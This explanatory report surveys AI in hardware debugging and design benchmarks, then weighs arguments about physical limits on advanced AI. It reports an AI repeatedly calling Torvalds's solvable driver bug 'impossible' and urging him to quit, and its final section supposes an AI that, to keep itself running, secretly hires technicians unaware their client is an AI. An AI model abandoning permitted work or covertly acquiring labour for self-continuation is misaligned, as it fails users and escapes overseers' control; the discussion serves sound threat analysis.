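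Before Brown could try the new version, he had to restore the old one. His programming device could not communicate with the memory chip on the board, so he heated one of the chip's pins with a soldering iron, lifted it and put tape underneath to isolate it. He then reloaded the original BIOS and soldered the pin back down. The second repair worked. Brown estimates that finding the bug alone would have taken him weeks.

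The other case came from Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, whose computer showed only a black screen with a new Intel graphics card. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* attributes the fault to how Linux handled an area reserved at the end of the card's memory. Programs should be able to use everything below that area, but Linux rounded its starting address up to a multiple of 128 kilobytes. This made the start of the reserved area look free, so programs could overwrite it. Rounding down instead solved the problem.

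Finding this small mistake took 24 rounds of added debugging code and 18 restarts. The AI wrote much of that code and analysed the results. Torvalds says in an August 2026 note on the repair, quoted in Willison (2026), that the AI "enormously helped". He adds that it several times called the problem "impossible and unsolvable" and suggested writing a report instead, and that it continued only because he insisted.

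Both faults were in software, like the regulator fault in Oxide's server, and the hardware mattered mainly because nobody could confirm a repair without running it on the real machine. These are also individual cases that people chose to report, so they show that AI can contribute to such work, but not how often it succeeds.

### Benchmarks that use design files

Success rates are available for an easier kind of hardware work, in which the AI reads and edits the files that describe a chip. Engineers write these files in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator runs them to predict how the chip will behave. For *HWE-Bench*, Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 417 real bugs from six open-source chip projects. They gave AI agents a description of each bug and the project's files, then tested the agents' repairs in simulation. The table shows the share of bugs each model fixed, with separate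 figures for CVA6, a small processor, and OpenTitan, a much larger security chip.

| Model | All 417 bugs | CVA6 (35 bugs) | OpenTitan (245 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 97.1% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 85.7% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.1% | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 52.5% | 85.7% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 68.6% | 47.3% |
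| Kimi K2.5 | 47.7% | 80.0% | 43.3% |

There were 45 bugs that no model fixed. Agents often edited the part of the design where the symptom appeared instead of the part that caused it. In one processor, for example, they changed the controller that reported an illegal instruction, but the fault was in the circuit that fetched it. Some repairs were in the right place but ignored how signals interact from one clock tick to the next. The Claude models rarely ran the available simulator, so they missed errors that a test would have revealed.

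These models are older than the one in the qubit study, so the scores probably understate what current AI can do. Results from later in 2026 also show how much repeated testing helps. *RTLDetective* (2026) compares two approaches on a different set of 194 bugs. A Qwen model fixed 79 with a single attempt at each. An agent fixed 167 (86.1 percent) by running simulations, using them to locate the fault and trying again.

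After the design code is finished, engineers use other programs to turn it into a layout, the pattern of transistors and wires that the factory will make. In July 2026, Deng, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this, using three kinds of agent and four language models on one small processor (*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*). Specialized instructions helped the agents understand the individual steps but did not ensure that they finished the whole process. Many failures came from commands that did not suit the version or mode of the layout program. Among agents that got about equally far, scores for design quality relative to time and cost differed by a factor of up to 141.

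*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found a similar gap between understanding and doing. GPT-5.5 scored 73.3 percent on questions about the causes of layout problems, but the models were much weaker at running layout programs through many stages. Some agents can still complete the process. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Design Conductor, which produced a processor layout from a short specification.

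Zhou and colleagues also compared repairing a known fault with looking for unknown ones. Three agents each repaired a faulty data converter in both of their attempts. They were then asked to write tests to expose 17 hidden faults without rejecting the correct design. The agent using GPT-5.6 caught all 17 in under 11 minutes. The one using Big-Pickle caught only one, and the one using DeepSeek-V4 scored zero because its tests rejected the correct design. Each agent had only one attempt at this task, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap between 17 and 1 is large.

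Circuit boards are the clearest example of recent progress. Routing a board means drawing copper tracks that connect its components without touching or crowding each other. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model, which plans the routes and revises them after failures, with an ordinary routing program that draws the tracks. In results reported in November on three sets of real board designs, the system completed 94.9 percent of the boards in one set and all of those in another without breaking a design rule. An earlier agent using GPT-5.4 had completed 42 percent of the first set and none of the second.

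The new system completed 40 percent of the boards in the third and hardest set, compared with 30 percent for a conventional program. Some of the boards it fully connected violated a requirement to route certain pairs of wires together, which fast signals need. Such a board could pass the basic checks and still fail when built and turned on.

None of these benchmarks includes a physical fault. The mistake is always in a file that the AI can read, the simulator gives the same answer every time, and the AI can usually inspect any signal inside the simulated chip. A defective chip, however, may have a correct design file. A simulation of Facebook's core 59 would presumably have computed 1.1 to the power 53 correctly, because the flaw was in one piece of silicon. High scores are therefore good evidence that AI can help design hardware, and some evidence that it could find design errors during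 bring-up, such as the two swapped data wires on Oxide's board. They are weak evidence that it can find a worn transistor or a cracked joint.

### Reasoning, measurements and hands

An AI may fail at hardware work because it reasons badly, lacks a measurement it needs, or cannot handle the device. The table gives the main limit in each case.

| Trial | Main limit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Measurements | The search tested circuits in only one place and environment |
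| Fixed-frequency qubits | Hands | People had to make, mount and cool the chip |
| Tunable qubit | Reasoning | The agent accepted a scan that missed part of the curve |
| Detector boards, small models | Reasoning | They could not interpret the test records |
| Detector board, Claude Opus 4.8 | Hands | A person has to inspect and repair the solder |
| SemiFA | Measurements | Images alone left several possible causes |
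| Brown's BIOS | Reasoning, then hands | The first repair was wrong, and recovery required soldering |
| Torvalds's graphics driver | Reasoning | The AI repeatedly wanted to give up |
| Design benchmarks | Reasoning | The files and simulators were available, but agents misused or misread them |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The tunable qubit's noisy signal could count as a measurement problem, but the same instruments produced a good curve once the researcher told the agent where to look. Several of Torvalds's 18 restarts were probably needed to collect evidence, no matter who was doing the reasoning.

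Reasoning is the most common limit in the table partly because of how researchers chose the trials. They picked devices that software already controlled, or faults with data already collected, so the AI could seldom fail for lack of physical tools such as a probe or a soldering iron. Better models have also helped most with reasoning. Yankelevich and colleagues report that newer models read measurement plots better, and at Brookhaven a larger model produced a diagnosis that the small ones could not.

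The qubit study comes closest to testing the whole job, because the agent chose its own measurements and acted on the results. But the agent had detailed instructions and a chip that was basically sound. A harder test would give an AI a dead circuit board, a set of instruments and no explanation for the failure, as Oxide's engineers had in 2021. An AI that could read only the computer's output might suspect a fault like the broken jumper wires in their test setup, but someone would have to test or replace the wires to confirm it.

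## Arguments over whether the physical world limits advanced AI

When researchers tried AI on physical equipment, people did nearly all the handling and some of the thinking. Some writers expect advanced AI always to need that help, or to stop improving for physical reasons. Others think the physical world will only slow it down. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "limit", which can mean several things:

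- A ceiling is a level of ability that AI cannot exceed, whatever the time and money available.
- A delay makes an ability arrive later, as when a wear test takes six weeks.
- A cost makes an ability more expensive, like the 3 to 5 percent of running time that Meta loses to interruptions.
- A dependence means that AI works only while someone else supplies what it needs, such as electricity or spare parts.

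Evidence of a delay or a cost is not evidence of a ceiling, though people often present it that way.

### Whether engineering takes more than intelligence

Bryan Cantrill's 2023 talk was a response to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. In the scenarios he had heard, a superintelligent program designs a weapon, such as a new disease or molecule-sized machines. Cantrill therefore asked whether intelligence is enough for engineering. He answered from Oxide's experience of building a server, which he considers easier than either weapon. His argument runs as follows:

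1. Oxide's worst faults could have ended the company, and the documentation was wrong about them.
2. The fixes were things that should not have worked, so a superintelligent machine would not have suggested them.
3. The engineers succeeded through resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity.
4. Computer programs lack these qualities.
5. Therefore AI can be a useful tool for engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously".

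Liron Shapira, a podcaster who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, devoted an episode to the talk. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) takes Cantrill to mean that physical engineering is too complex for any AI to outperform a human team. He responds, "I completely disagree." Shapira's reading is slightly stronger than Cantrill's conclusion, since an AI that cannot work alone might still make a team much better.

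The best reply to Cantrill is that his engineers lacked information, not character. When Oxide's processor kept resetting, the regulator's missing message would have produced the same symptoms as a fault elsewhere on the board. Nobody could have told the two causes apart by reasoning alone, so an engineer had to record the messages.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments an engineer needs. Suppose a fault has 64 possible causes. Checking them one by one could take 63 tests, but tests that each rule out half the remaining causes would find the right one in six. No method that relies on yes-or-no tests can guarantee fewer than six. Real tests seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, and the true cause may not be on the list. Still, better reasoning seems able to shorten the delay that experiments cause, but not remove it.

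The second premise assumes that an intelligent machine would trust the manual. Good engineers treat a manual as evidence that may be wrong, and they try an unlikely fix if it is easy to test. The network card that needed two reset signals already worked in ordinary servers. Recording the activity on the reset wire in one of those servers would have revealed the second signal. Comparing a working machine with a broken one is a standard method, and Oxide used it on other faults.

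It may be impossible to settle whether a program can be curious in the human sense, but repairing hardware depends on what the engineer does. In practice, it matters more whether AI keeps trying after failures, follows up odd results and asks others for help. The evidence is mixed. The AI that helped Linus Torvalds repair a graphics driver tried to give up several times, as Cantrill might have predicted. The agent that calibrated a quantum chip checked its data without being asked, but still accepted a bad result. Persistence has been one of AI's strengths in mathematics, which requires no physical work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

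Teamwork is a harder case because the clue about the regulator came from someone at AMD. An AI, however intelligent, would have needed access to that person or to some record of what they knew, as would any human engineer.

Nobody gave Oxide's faults to an AI at the time, so the cases show only what a human team needed. They are still relevant to the fears Cantrill was answering. An AI that designed a new weapon would probably also go through many failed prototypes, which would take time and materials and might attract attention.

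Oxide now uses AI much as Cantrill's conclusion suggests. Its policy on language models encourages employees to use them, for example to answer questions about long data sheets, but holds employees responsible for the results. The policy advises against relying on a model for debugging, and says there is little to lose by asking one but perhaps also little to gain. It also mentions that models have debugged I2C, a two-wire connection between chips, from a screenshot of an oscilloscope trace. That is close to the work in Cantrill's stories, although a person had already connected the probe and chosen what to record.

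*Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) announces that Oxide is now using Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to find and patch security flaws in everything from its firmware to its network software. The marketing post gives no results.

### Whether hardware has almost stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a different argument, about the chips that AI runs on. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, recounts his earlier work on running models with fewer bits per number, a field he left partly because its returns were diminishing. In December 2025 he published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but Dettmers also requires it to do physical work. The essay's argument has four premises:

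1. Computation is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but moving data to the arithmetic circuits improves much less.
2. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply much of that growth at little extra cost.
3. GPUs stopped improving in performance for their price around 2018. Since then they have gained from one-off features, such as stacked memory and shorter number formats, which are almost used up. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
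4. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

Dettmers concluded that perhaps one or two years of scaling remained, that AGI would not happen, and that superintelligence is a fantasy.

The first premise is largely right. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes from its main memory in that time, or one byte for every 295 operations. When a model writes a word for a single user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is only one operation per byte. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and speeding up those circuits alone would not help the user. If the chip serves 300 users together, it can use each parameter 300 times per read and keep the circuits busy.

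Dettmers also points out that storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 lets a chip move four times as many numbers in the same time, but that the size can then be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

The best-known reply came a week later from Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, a company that rents out computing power. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical speed, and that answering users' questions often uses less than 10 percent. He also points out that the models of late 2025 had trained on older chips, so they were little evidence of what the newest clusters could do. Turck (2026), in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, brought the two together to debate these claims.

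Raising utilization from 20 percent to 100 would make training five times faster. That would meet developers' needs for about 14 months if they wanted four times as much computation every year. Some of the unused speed cannot be recovered, because chips are often idle while they wait for data, as Dettmers says. Fu's figures therefore show that Dettmers's deadline was too early, but better utilization is another one-off gain.

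Predictions about the limits of chips also have a poor record. As a doctoral student, tim_dettmers argued in an earlier comment that nobody could build a chip as dense as the brain, because it would overheat and manufacturing was too unreliable. The comment's example was memory with extra layers, which had such low yields that it was barely worth making. Stacked memory is now standard in large AI accelerators. The point about heat is stronger, but a data centre doesn't need to be as compact as a brain. It also doesn't have to run on what one body can digest, which Dettmers gives as the limit on human intelligence.

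Progress since the essay counts against its conclusion more than against its account of hardware. Dettmers thought that AI might be reaching a plateau, but in 2026 AI solved major open problems in mathematics. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits better algorithms for much of the improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

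Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B, so 10²⁶ operations is less than three times as many. Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months at 40 percent utilization. Operators already keep clusters of that size productive more than 90 percent of the time, so hardware faults did not hold these models back.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, but a reply on the same page points out that it applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. backslashN also warns that if a frontier model needs less hardware, more people can train one unobserved, which could undermine international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters.

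The effects of better algorithms are difficult to separate from those of more hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models' capabilities with the computation used to train them. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the computation, its software is three times as efficient. But some methods work well only in large training runs, so part of the apparent software gain depended on the extra hardware.

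Kaplan's account most weakens the fourth premise, that model design has little room left to improve. Dettmers himself warned that expensive hardware would become a liability if research produced larger gains than scaling, and his own coding project began with 32 GPUs. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

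On robots, Dettmers argues that physical-world training data is too expensive to collect, that factories are already automated, and that most remaining tasks are not worth automating. The last two points are about economic value, so they don't show that robots could never do the work. If AI progress slows as he expects, the evidence so far suggests that further progress will become more expensive, not that there is a fixed limit on what machines can do.

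### How fast AI research can go on the same chips

The bottleneck argument is that even if AI becomes very good at research, it would spend much of its time waiting. The first premise is that research advances only as fast as someone can test ideas. The second is that tests need chips, which take months to make and depend on factories that take years to build.

The opposing idea is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without needing new chips. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the larger workforce finishes the second in 4.5 months, the third in 3.4, and so on. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so some other limit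 would have to stop the process. If each doubling instead needed 2.5 times as much work, the second would take 7.5 months and the third 9.4, and progress would slow down.

This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, although they share the same chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that drops this assumption:

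software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. With C fixed, doubling L speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. In the first example, the second doubling would then take 6.1 months instead of 4.5, and progress would slow very gradually instead of exploding. However, better algorithms may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would have the same effect as adding chips and restore some of the acceleration.

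Even this formula has no ceiling, because enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Economists use a more general form:

progress = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the equation becomes Greenblatt's. If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a maximum for any given number of chips. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased and computing power stayed the same.

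| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times faster | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 14 | 54 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 45 | No limit |

The three cases are fairly close with ten times the labour but completely different with unlimited labour, so data from today's companies can't easily settle which is right. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the records of four AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In one, labour could readily replace computing power. In the other, which allowed for experiments becoming more expensive as frontier models grow, labour was a poor substitute.

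A maximum of this kind holds only for a fixed number of chips. Adding chips raises it, so it limits the speed of research but not what AI can eventually do.

Past software progress may have depended on growing hardware, which is another reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If many methods are like this, researchers with a fixed number of chips would progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. The companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

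The best direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

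Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power. METR estimates that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, but Tadepalli puts the share below half once the extra computing power is counted. For example, if labour and computing power had grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the acceleration under Greenblatt's exponents. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra labour, it would account for 44 percent of the acceleration.

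*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a more sceptical explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have been the cause. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later. In any case, Anthropic's number of chips was not fixed, so its record can't show what software alone would do.

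Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well. A new training method can be judged by whether it lowers a model's prediction error on unseen text, even if nobody understands why it does.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, adds that better training data has contributed more than better model designs since 2019, mainly through improved filtering and AI-generated data. These improvements require experiments but no new factories. Patel's study of this one question cost tens of thousands of dollars in GPU time, perhaps as much as $100,000.

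Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both accept that an explosion is possible, so neither treats chips and factories as a firm barrier.

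Outside AI research, many experiments happen in factories and laboratories instead of on computers. If a fraction f of a project's time goes to physical steps that AI cannot shorten, the whole project can become at most 1/f times faster. For example, if a new chip takes 24 months to design and 6 to manufacture and test, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from 30 months to 6, making the project five times faster. If the first version had a flaw, making a second would add several months. Better predictions could avoid the second attempt, but manufacturing the first would still take time.

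### Whether AI would need people to maintain its hardware

Even an AI with unlimited abilities would run on hardware that constantly fails. Some people find this reassuring because humans repair that hardware, supply its electricity and make its replacements. They reason that an AI trying to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. Cantrill makes the related point that AI's lack of arms and legs would matter a great deal if it tried to kill everyone.

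Failure records allow a rough estimate of how long AI could run without repairs. At IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, half the machines would have failed after 14 to 34 months if nobody replaced any. But a trained model can run on a small part of a cluster. A cluster of 2,000 servers failing at 5 percent a month would take about 12 years to get down to its last server, although wear would probably shorten that.

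Power and cooling would fail long before a lack of new chips became a problem. When a Dutch data centre overheated in July 2026, technicians had to restart the cooling pumps. Power stations also need fuel, maintenance and staff.

The best reply is that an AI could hire people to do the work it needs without depending on humanity as a whole. Companies that rent cloud computers already rely on technicians they never meet, and an AI with money could do the same through an ordinary contract. The technicians might not know that their customer was an AI, in which case they would not think to refuse. The AI would still need people, but hiring them this way would remove most of the bargaining power that people might expect to have. A small workforce might also be enough, in which case the AI's need for labour would give it no reason to look after everyone else.

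Robots could end the dependence on human workers, but they would have to do far more than replace servers. The table gives rough estimates of how soon the effects would show if people stopped doing each kind of work.

| Work that people do now | When its absence would matter | What robots or automatic systems would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Run power stations, the grid and cooling | Hours to weeks | Deliver fuel, switch equipment and repair breakdowns |
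| Replace servers, drives and cables | Months to years | Find the right part, handle connectors and move stock |
| Make new chips | Years | Run a chip factory and repair its machines |
| Supply chemicals, metals and spare parts | Months to years, as stocks run out | Operate mines, chemical plants and transport |
| Maintain the robots | Weeks to years | Repair robots and build new ones |

Some physical work is much easier to automate than the rest. Dettmers notes that China already has fully automated factories and that robots do well in controlled settings. A data centre is such a setting, and its owner could design the racks to suit robots. Repairing a flooded mine or a broken machine in a chip factory is closer to the debugging in Cantrill's stories, where each fault is different. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at about human speed, but running a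 supply chain would require far more than that.

Fault-tolerant software also slightly reduces the dependence, because a cluster that works around broken machines can wait longer for repairs. A stockpile of spare chips would have a similar effect.

The argument also depends on the AI planning ahead and caring whether it keeps running, since otherwise it would have no reason to protect the people who maintain it. Even an AI that did both would have this reason only for as long as it needed them, and it would also have a reason to encourage the automation of power stations, mines and chip factories, which companies already pursue to save money.
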